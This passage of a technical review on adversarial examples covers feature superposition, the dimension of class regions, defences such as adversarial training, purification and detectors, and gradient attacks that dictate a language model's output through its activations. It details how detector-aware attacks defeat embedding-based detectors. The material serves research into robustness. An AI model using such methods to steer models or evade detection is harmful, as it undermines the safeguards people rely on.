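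Stevinson and colleagues attribute the transfer of perturbations between networks to how the networks arrange their features. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps between features are the same in both, and so is the best perturbation. They tested this by training pairs of networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. The inputs of some classes tended to be active together, and training tends to give such inputs directions that interfere little with each other.

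| Relations between inputs | Similarity of feature arrangements (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Successful transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| All classes related in a fixed cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks trained on the same task should learn similar weights. The networks trained on independent inputs are a counterexample, because they were more than 95% accurate but shared few weaknesses. In this experiment, transfer required both a shared task and data that favoured one arrangement of the features.

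Networks trained on photographs often share an arrangement of classes, with similar ones such as cats and dogs close together. But when Stevinson and colleagues adapted a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other images to CIFAR-10, the arrangement of the ten classes varied randomly from run to run. If attacks still transfer between networks like these, a shared arrangement of classes in the final layer cannot be the reason.

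### Tests on vision transformers

To control superposition in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers. For each attack from class s to class t, they predicted the effect on every other class c from the overlap w_c·(w_t − w_s). They compared this prediction with how far the perturbation moved the image along class c's input gradient. In one attack from truck to car, the perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

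On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and fell to 0.16 when it had ten, the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Some correlation is likely with this method because the class scores are linear functions of the narrow layer, so any attack that moves the activations along w_t − w_s will change the other classes' scores in proportion to their overlaps. The result shows that attacks do roughly this when the layer is narrow, but it doesn't show that the overlaps make the attacks possible.

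Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions that account for 95% of the variance in the activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that regularisation may create vulnerability, whereas in the work on leftover weights, weight decay is a possible remedy. The disagreement can't be settled from the correlation, which describes the form of an attack but not the size of the perturbation it needs.

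Widening the narrow layer from two dimensions to ten hardly protected the CIFAR-10 networks against PGD attacks. The average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that a lack of capacity does not cause the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve with width. But the figures also show that superposition among the classes in the final layer is not the main cause in these networks. Superposition in earlier layers could still be the main cause, but testing that would require identifying the features there and varying their overlap.

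## How much of input space a model confidently assigns to a class

The explanations so far examine the inputs near a natural image. Another approach is to work out which inputs, across the whole input space, a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". Most of these inputs look like television static. Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because a network's "cat" region spreads so widely that every other image lies close to it.

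### Confident answers on static

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues tested several models on "rubbish class" inputs, which a person would not put in any of the classes. They drew each input value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 50%.

| Model | Data | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
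| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The linear explanation also accounts for these results, because a linear score has no upper limit. Suppose one of two classes outscores the other by 2 at some input, which gives it a probability of 88%. Without a constant term, tripling the input triples the lead to 6 and raises the probability to 99.8%. A linear model is therefore most confident far from its training data. The units of an RBF network hardly respond there, so no class gets a high probability.

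*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that deep ReLU networks behave like the linear model. A ReLU network divides input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and is exactly linear within each. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between the class scores grow steadily, and the confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every input, provided no two classes have identical weights in any region. The paper also proves that in RBF networks, the probabilities of all the classes become nearly equal far from the training data.

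The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are limited to the range from black to white. However, about two thirds of the values in each MNIST noise image used in 2014 lay outside that range.

But networks are also confident about meaningless images within the normal range. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the network's confidence. For MNIST, fewer than 50 generations produced unrecognisable images that the network classified as each digit with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder, and when the algorithm changed pixels one by one, only 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99% after 20,000 generations, with a median confidence of 21.59%. When it evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after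 5,000 generations.

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a network may assign far more of the input space to a class than the class's training examples occupy. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that finding inputs in this extra space did not require the elaborate search Nguyen's team had used, at least for small images. On CIFAR-10, they took random noise and added a single gradient step towards a chosen class. The network then gave that class at least 50% confidence in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes.

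### Measuring the region for a class

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how far these regions extend. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above a threshold, which was 80% in their ImageNet experiments. To collect samples from it, they used the following procedure:

1. Start from static, with every value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
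2. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises the log probability of the class.
3. Return any value below 0 or above 1 to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability reaches the threshold.

They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the dimension with the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour method. The table gives the participation ratios for networks without adversarial training.

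| Data | Input values | Natural images of one class | Perceptual manifold of one class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

The two-nearest-neighbour estimates for the networks were also well above the 20 to 24 for natural images, but they were still rising at a million samples, so they are only lower bounds.

They repeated the measurement with CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text. For descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the results resembled those for ImageNet. The search also found confident matches for a control prompt that describes nothing, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The samples for every prompt looked like noise. Evidently, a network can have regions of confident matches for a prompt without having learned a corresponding concept.

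Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between people and machines "exponential misalignment". To show how it could cause adversarial examples, they modelled a class as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D. The expected squared distance from a random point of the cube to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

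where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a mean square of 1/6, and each of these D − d directions contributes that much. The second term is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough in its own d directions. For D = 3,072 and a wide ellipsoid with d = 250, the squared distance is 470, so the distance is about 21.7. With d = 3,060 it is only about 1.4.

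Under this model, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and random points should lie further from them. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and clearly found both trends. As robustness increased, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the average squared distance covered by the search rose from nearly zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

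Even the most robust networks had participation ratios far above the figure of 10 for natural images. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs, and none of its samples were recognisable. Recognisable animals appeared only in a few classes of the most robust networks. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a horse, a dog and a deer, whose classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

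### What the estimates measure

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has as many dimensions as the input space. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if the network is 90% confident in one image, it is more than 80% confident in every image close enough to it. Those images form a small ball with 3,072 dimensions. This applies to robust networks too, so the estimates can only describe how the sampled points are spread.

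That spread may come from the static in which the search starts. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give an approximate formula for the participation ratio (PR) of a finite sample:

1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

Here P is the number of samples, Q is the number of values in each, and γ is the ratio for unlimited samples and values. For pure static, γ is infinite, so the last term disappears. A million images of static would therefore have a ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's image size and about 130,800 at ImageNet's. These are almost exactly the figures for the ordinary networks.

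Two other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues agree with this. In ordinary networks, the search hardly moved the images, and the variance of the samples was close to 0.1 in nearly every direction, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, for evenly distributed static. So the sampled "cats" were still essentially the original static, with slight adversarial changes. They show that a confident "cat" lies next to almost any image of static. But the high dimension estimate then results from this short distance, so it cannot explain why the distance is short.

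A blogger who criticised the study started the search from plain-coloured images instead and got a participation ratio of about 3 and a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. Plain colours differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue, so the starting images alone would again give a ratio of 3.

In an appendix to the study, Salvatore and colleagues partly address the choice of starting point. They searched for the class "truck" from photographs of other things and compared the distances with those from static. The distances were slightly shorter from photographs, and networks with long distances from static also had long distances from photographs. This supports using static to study how close a class is to natural images, but it does not test whether the dimension estimates depend on the starting point.

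An older method avoids the problem. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random flat slices of input space for inputs that the network confidently assigned to a given class. Flat surfaces in random positions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In a room, for example, two planes usually meet but two lines usually do not. If slices of CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space need about 50 dimensions before they reliably contain a "cat", the "cat" region has about 3,022 dimensions. By this measure, too, the class regions of well-trained CIFAR-10 networks had more than 3,000 dimensions, and the distribution of starting points made no difference.

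Fort and colleagues' method measures how large a region looks from the starting image, so the result depends on the region's width and its distance from that image. A full-dimensional ball whose radius is half the distance from the image to its centre would count as having only 768 dimensions, a quarter of the total. Their result is good evidence that the class regions look wide from a typical image, and leftover noise in the samples does not explain it.

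The comparison with people is less secure. Salvatore and colleagues used natural images to represent what people perceive as a class, but people also recognise a cat in many images that no camera would produce. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after faint noise is added to every pixel, so the set of images people recognise as a cat is full-dimensional too. Faint noise barely changes the participation ratio, but strong noise in the background can raise it a lot. Suppose a cat photograph fills a quarter of a CIFAR-10-sized image and static fills the rest. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, the ratio for the combined images is about 230. For images of this kind, the blogger got roughly 250 from both estimators, which is close to the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

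The participation ratio for natural images is disputed. Fort and colleagues reported 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, rather than about 10. But they also found that about 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, which limits the ratio to at most 121, so the lower figure is more credible.

### Small regions that are close to everything

A set's dimension does not determine its volume or its distance from a random point. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, yet the ellipsoid formula gives it an expected squared distance of 468 from a random point, about the same as for the wide ellipsoid with 250 dimensions. The participation ratio is the same for large and small balls because shrinking a set evenly in every direction leaves the ratio unchanged.

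A region with little volume can still be close to almost every point because of concentration of measure. In a 2014 experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 934 of 1,000 noise images. About half of these errors were "frog" and none were "truck", so the "truck" region must occupy very little of the noise. Yet a single gradient step towards "truck" succeeded every time.

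The flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues gives a distance of only about 3.1 between a typical noise image and a class that covers one noise image in a thousand. This is small compared with the noise image's length of about 55, so adversarial examples do not require a class to fill much of the input space.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, tried to measure directly how much of input space receives each output score in small networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. A negative score means "0" and a positive score means "1". In one of the networks, real digits scored between about −20 and 12, but the great majority of possible images scored around −55, which is an extremely confident "0". Images scoring −20 were rarer by a factor of about e²⁰⁰⁰ and higher scores were rarer still, so this network classifies almost the entire input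 space as "0".

These counts are rough, and at least one is wrong. Liu and colleagues reported a factor of e⁵⁵⁰⁰ for a score of 18, but there are only about e⁴³⁴⁷ different images of that size. They also inspected hundreds of sampled images and found no recognisable digits, even among images that scored like real ones. This supports the claim that networks accept far more images than people do, and it doesn't rely on an estimate of dimension.

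### Whether fewer dimensions would make a network robust

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires reducing the dimension of a network's perceptual manifolds to that of human ones. The trend across 18 networks does not establish this, because resistance to attack could lower the dimension estimates. If small changes hardly affect a network, a search that starts from static has to change the image a lot before the network confidently assigns it to a class. The samples then lose the randomness of the static, and the participation ratio falls.

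The confidence threshold may also contribute to the trend. The robust ImageNet networks typically gave correctly classified photographs a confidence of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often gave 85% or more. With a threshold of 80%, many real photographs of cats lie outside a robust network's "cat" region. Scaling down an ordinary network's class scores would similarly leave fewer inputs above the threshold, and the search would have to go further to find them, but robust accuracy would stay the same. Setting the threshold separately for each network, such as at its median confidence on real photographs, would make the comparison fairer.

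Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend in their slice experiments, where networks with higher-dimensional class regions coped better with random noise and common image corruptions. The dimension rose with more training images and fell when the training labels were randomly shuffled. The two results do not directly contradict each other, since Fort and colleagues did not attack these networks and used a different estimator. But they show that a lower dimension is not, in general, a sign of a better network.

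A network could have a perceptual manifold with as few dimensions as natural images and still assign the wrong images to the class, because the manifold may extend in different directions. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in their samples with those of natural images. In ordinary networks, these directions matched no better than chance, and in the most robust networks only slightly better. Samples from robust networks had more of the smooth, large-scale structure of photographs than samples from ordinary networks, but less than real photographs have.

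None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension. A direct test would be to train a network to reduce it without using adversarial examples, keep its confidence on real photographs the same, and then attack it.

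## What defences show about the cause

A defence can test an explanation as well as protect a model. If classifiers err because training doesn't constrain their predictions near the data, then training them on correctly labelled inputs from that region should help. If they err because an attack has pushed the input off the data manifold, then moving it back should restore the correct prediction, and a detector should be able to measure the displacement. Discarding the directions in which natural images hardly vary should also help. Researchers have tried all of these approaches.

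### Adversarial training of a linear model

Adversarial training means training on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out exactly what it does to logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be w·x + b. The ordinary loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), so it is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign. The worst perturbation within an L∞ budget of ε moves the score by ε‖w‖₁ in the wrong direction. The loss on the perturbed input is therefore

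ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

(The formula as printed also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only when y is +1.)

The L∞ distance from an input to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁. If d is this distance, counted as negative for misclassified inputs, the loss becomes ζ(‖w‖₁(ε − d)). This is small only when d is well above ε, so training tends to move the boundary more than ε away from every training point.

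The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the term is inside the loss function. If the term equals 2, it raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31 for a correctly classified image with a score of magnitude 1. If the score has magnitude 10, the loss stays below 0.001. The penalty therefore practically vanishes for correctly classified inputs far from the boundary, while weight decay penalises the weights however far away the inputs are. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let it train but had no benefit. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

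Unlike a linear model, whose slope is the same everywhere, a deep network can in principle be flat around each training point and still give different points different outputs.

### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues trained deep networks on the average of the loss on each image and the loss on its FGSM version, which cut the error rate under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. Perturbations made for the original network made the new network misclassify 19.6% of the digits. The new network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% when it was wrong.

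These figures only concern FGSM. In 2017 Madry and colleagues trained on PGD examples instead and stated the goal as a problem with two levels. In the notation of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, it is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation δ within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ on the inputs this search finds. In Madry and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a wide network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 95.1% of images under FGSM and none under PGD. Training on PGD examples raised accuracy under PGD to 45.8%.

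The network trained with FGSM learned to handle the points found using the linear approximation, but it still made errors elsewhere within the budget. We would expect this if networks are roughly linear over a short distance but not over the whole budget.

### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported in July 2026 that RobustBench's newest entry dated from 2024. MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies networks after adversarial training, led on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher figure for ImageNet, from a vision transformer with a billion parameters trained on about a billion captioned web images.

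| Network | Data and L∞ budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Madry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% (PGD only) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Amini and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | – | 71.0% |

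An ordinary network scores about 0% on the same CIFAR-10 test, so correcting a model near its training data removes most of the errors. Some of the protection also carries over to other norms. Wang and colleagues trained only against L∞ attacks, yet their network beat the previous best results for networks trained this way by about 14 percentage points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks.

Robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Across 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks, Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features predicts such a loss, because a robust network can't use some of the patterns that help classify natural images. But a network that lacks the capacity or data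 to fit the harder training task would also lose accuracy.

### Scaling up, and pictures that people misjudge

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts that robustness will level off at about 90%, even with perfectly realistic images. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

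The slow gains from more data are consistent with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument that training points cover very little of the space around the manifold. This is weak evidence, though, because losses in ordinary training also tend to follow formulas of this kind.

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, labelled the altered images. The people were right about 64% of the time, some 25 percentage points less often than on the unaltered versions. The team counted an altered image as valid if two of the four labellers, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like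 the wrong class.

An image whose correct answer has changed is not an adversarial example, and excluding such images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. If the human labellers would have classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks. This agreement may be partly luck, since the human figure comes from three labellers from the research team and the ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the largest training run.

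The study does show that perturbations made against ordinary networks look like noise, which people ignore, while those made against robust networks sometimes change what the picture shows. The usual perturbation budget is large enough for this, at least on images of 32 by 32 pixels. In some of the remaining "errors", therefore, the image has crossed a border between classes, and a perfect classifier would change its answer too. Robust networks still need not sort images into categories as people would, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

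### What adversarial training repairs

Robust networks seem to have less superposition than ordinary ones. Their perceptual manifolds also have a lower participation ratio, which Salvatore and colleagues measured at about 250, compared with about 3,060 for ordinary networks. Either difference could be a result of robustness instead of its cause.

Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training on pixels protected their network far better against attacks on pixels than against attacks on a generator's latent code. Srinivas and colleagues found that robust networks respond less to off-manifold noise. Most of the improvement therefore seems to occur off the manifold, which supports the weaker causal claim that off-manifold sensitivity accounts for much of the vulnerability.

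Training on FGSM examples succeeded where training on noise failed, which also supports the linear account of how small changes combine. However, adversarial training cannot separate this account from the off-manifold account, because its training examples are both aligned with the gradient and almost entirely off the manifold.

### Moving the input back

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to return the input to the data manifold. This tests the off-manifold account more directly, because if leaving the manifold causes the error, the classifier should be correct again once the input is back.

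Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa introduced in 2018, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). The part of it that matters here is a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. The defence works as follows:

1. Train the generator on unaltered images.
2. For each new input x, start from several random lists z and adjust each by gradient descent to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and the input.
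3. Keep the closest generated image and discard the input.
4. Give the generated image to the classifier.

Whatever the attacker does, the classifier only receives images from the generator's manifold. Later in 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested the defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found images exactly on that manifold, close to real digits, that the classifier still got wrong. Perfect projection onto the manifold would leave these images unchanged, but the search in step 2 sometimes changes them, which gives some accidental protection. A different attack on the complete defence succeeded 45% of the time.

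Diffusion purification, from Nie, Guo and colleagues' *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), does not search for the closest image:

1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the input.
2. Use a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

A full-budget coordinated perturbation survives the noise added before the diffusion model runs, even when the noise is several times larger at each value. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per value, for example, is over six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Its values mostly cancel along any single direction, so its standard deviation in the perturbation's direction is still only 0.2. The perturbation has a length of 1.74 in that direction, which is almost nine standard deviations. This counts against the usual explanation, that the noise drowns the perturbation and the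 diffusion model then restores the picture. The perturbation disappears only if the diffusion model removes it along with the noise.

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 for one common network. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used an attack better suited to a defence with many random steps and measured about 47%. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2025) found that robust accuracy was only about 24% when the random numbers were held fixed, and that purified images were further from the originals than the attacked images had been. Much of the protection therefore comes from randomness, which makes it hard for the attacker to align the perturbation with the gradient. This supports the linear account better than it supports the idea that purification undoes a displacement.

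Purification may not need a learned manifold. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack generally on par with the best methods that use no extra data. But an attack designed for this method might well lower that accuracy, as happened with diffusion purification.

### Landing on the wrong part of the manifold

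Even perfect projection onto the data manifold can put an input in the wrong class. Suppose all cat images lie on one line and all dog images lie on a parallel line 1 unit away. If an attacker moves a cat image 0.6 units straight towards the dog line, the closest point on the manifold is now a dog image. Denoising with a diffusion model is similarly ambiguous, because a noisy image may be compatible with several classes and the output can show only one.

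Projection also removes only the off-manifold component of a perturbation. In Shamir and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, about 3% of an ordinary perturbation's squared length lay along the manifold. If a perturbation used the full budget of 1.74, projection would leave an on-manifold component of about 0.3. Attacks restricted to the manifold needed an average length of 1.87, so the classifier should nearly always recover. This explains why purification does well against attackers who do not expect it. An attacker who expects it can put the full 1.74 along the manifold, which is close to the average needed, so many images would remain open to attack even with a perfect purifier.

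These figures rely on autoencoders to estimate the manifold, so the autoencoders' weaknesses affect them. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified images on the generator's manifold, which requires no such estimate. Those images are enough to reject the strong causal claim that a classifier errs only because its input has left the manifold. Purification still works against attackers who have not prepared for it, which is evidence for the weaker claim that off-manifold directions make attacks much easier.

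### Measuring the displacement

A detector tries to recognise altered inputs so that the system can reject them. Ma, Li and colleagues proposed a geometric detector in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. With distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

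LID = −1 / average of ln(rⱼ / r_k)

Suppose a point lies on a line, with its four nearest neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.7. If the point moves 4 units straight off the line, the distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5 and 5.7. Because they are now much more alike, the estimate rises to 5.9. A high value can therefore indicate that a point has left a low-dimensional surface. Ma and colleagues computed this estimate from the activations in each layer of a network and used the values to train a logistic regression to separate altered images from clean ones.

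*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this score and three others to models that link pictures with text, including CLIP and ALBEF. The simplest of the other three is the average distance between an image's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) and the ten nearest embeddings of clean images. The paper measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for guessing.

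With an attack budget of 8/255, the nearest-neighbour score detected altered images with an AUC of 99.65% for one version of CLIP on ImageNet. In the same model, altered images had more of their embedding in directions that clean images rarely use. Detection was less reliable when the attack targeted ALBEF's combined representation of picture and text. In that case, the AUC on ImageNet was 52% for the nearest-neighbour score and 81% for the best of the four scores.

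Detectors generally do much worse when the attacker takes them into account. The table gives Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' results for attacks on images in Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Model | Score | AUC, attacker unaware | AUC, attacker aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, convolutional | Nearest neighbours | 99.99% | 67.82% |
| CLIP, transformer | Nearest neighbours | 100% | 61.16% |
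| ALBEF | Nearest neighbours | 99.75% | 51.38% |
| CLIP, convolutional | LID | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| CLIP, transformer | LID | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| ALBEF | LID | 94.99% | 71.78% |

An AUC of 31.56% means that the altered images usually scored as more normal than the clean ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call their method robust to such attacks. On COCO, another set of captioned photographs, the LID results for the same kind of attack are better, at 84% to 93%, but the nearest-neighbour score fell to between 68% and 74%.

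The detector's scores measure displacement in the model's embeddings, not in pixel space. The attacks were designed to move the embeddings, so a large displacement there partly confirms that they worked. In pixel space, a random perturbation of the same length goes about as far off the manifold as an adversarial one and usually does no harm. Detection therefore supports the claim that ordinary attacks produce unusual internal states, but it offers little support for the claim that leaving the manifold causes the error. To the extent that detector-aware attacks still fool the model, they show that an error does not require a large measured displacement.

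### Discarding redundant dimensions

If adversarial perturbations work because of directions in which natural images hardly vary, the simplest defence is to remove those directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which the training images vary most, and a defender can keep only the first few. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance. If a network's gradient had no relation to the data, restricting an attacker to those 216 would make the shortest successful perturbation √(3,072/216), or 3.8, times as long.

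Haldar and colleagues cite studies by Alemany and Pissinou (2020) and by Aparne and colleagues (2022) in which PCA did not make networks more robust. They see this as a gap between theory and observation, because their own earlier work and that of Melamed and colleagues trace vulnerability to redundant dimensions. They attribute the gap to slow learning, because the directions that PCA keeps still differ greatly in variance. Training can therefore stop with the boundary too close to the data even when no redundant dimension is left.

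Two other factors may contribute. Gradients are related to the data, and PCA may keep the directions most useful to an attacker. It keeps high-variance directions, and Xiao and colleagues found attacks along these more damaging than attacks along low-variance ones.

The new network's initial weights may also cancel the benefit. For a unit with n inputs, standard initialization gives each weight a typical size of 1/√n, so the unit's weights have an L2 length of about 1 whether n is 3,072 or 216. A network trained from scratch on the reduced images therefore starts out about as sensitive to a perturbation of a given L2 length as one trained on the full images. The factor of 3.8 applies only to a network that keeps its old weights and loses some of its inputs.

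The failure of PCA as a defence counts against the view that redundant dimensions are the main source of vulnerability. The failure is compatible with the linear account, since an aligned perturbation in 216 dimensions still has about 15 times (√216) the typical effect of a random one. But the linear account does not predict how robust the retrained network will be, because that depends on the weights it learns.

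## The same failure in language models and learned reward models

An attack on an image works because it can change each of thousands of values slightly, which isn't possible with text. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000. The smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token, and adding a single "not" can reverse the correct answer. Limiting the number of changed tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, whereas keeping pixel changes small usually does preserve the correct answer for a photograph.

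The first layer of a language model converts each token into a continuous vector of hundreds or thousands of activations, which later layers transform. A small model with 512 numbers per token, each stored in 16 bits, has 2⁸¹⁹² possible vectors for each position. Only about 50,000 of them correspond to tokens, so no text can produce almost all of these vectors.

### Controlling a model through its activations

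Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a model's output an attacker could dictate by changing these vectors directly. Each experiment started from random text and a random continuation, and used gradient descent to look for a change to the first few vectors that made the model produce exactly that continuation. The longest continuation that worked in half of the attempts, t, grew in proportion to the number of vectors the attacker controlled, a:

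t = κ·a

The constant κ differs from model to model. The last column of the table converts it into the number of input bits an attacker must control to determine one output bit.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
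| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27 | 29 |

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, changing a single token's vector could determine more than a hundred output tokens. Restricting the attacker to half of the numbers in the vector halved that number, as did requiring the same change to work on two texts at once. In the smallest Pythia model, putting up to 100 other tokens between the altered vector and the output made no difference, and with 2,000 tokens in between, the vector still determined about eight output tokens.

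Fort attributes adversarial examples to a mismatch in dimensions, which makes attacks easy when the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. The figures in the last column are fairly constant within the Pythia family, which supports this. But Phi-1 needs three times as many bits as the Pythia model with vectors of the same length, so training matters too.

Fort also tried replacing tokens in the smallest Pythia model. It took replacing about eight tokens to dictate one output token, so a freely chosen vector was about 200 times as powerful as a freely chosen token. Counting bits predicts a factor of about 500. The agreement is rough, but it suggests that a fixed vocabulary protects a model largely by giving an attacker few dimensions to change.

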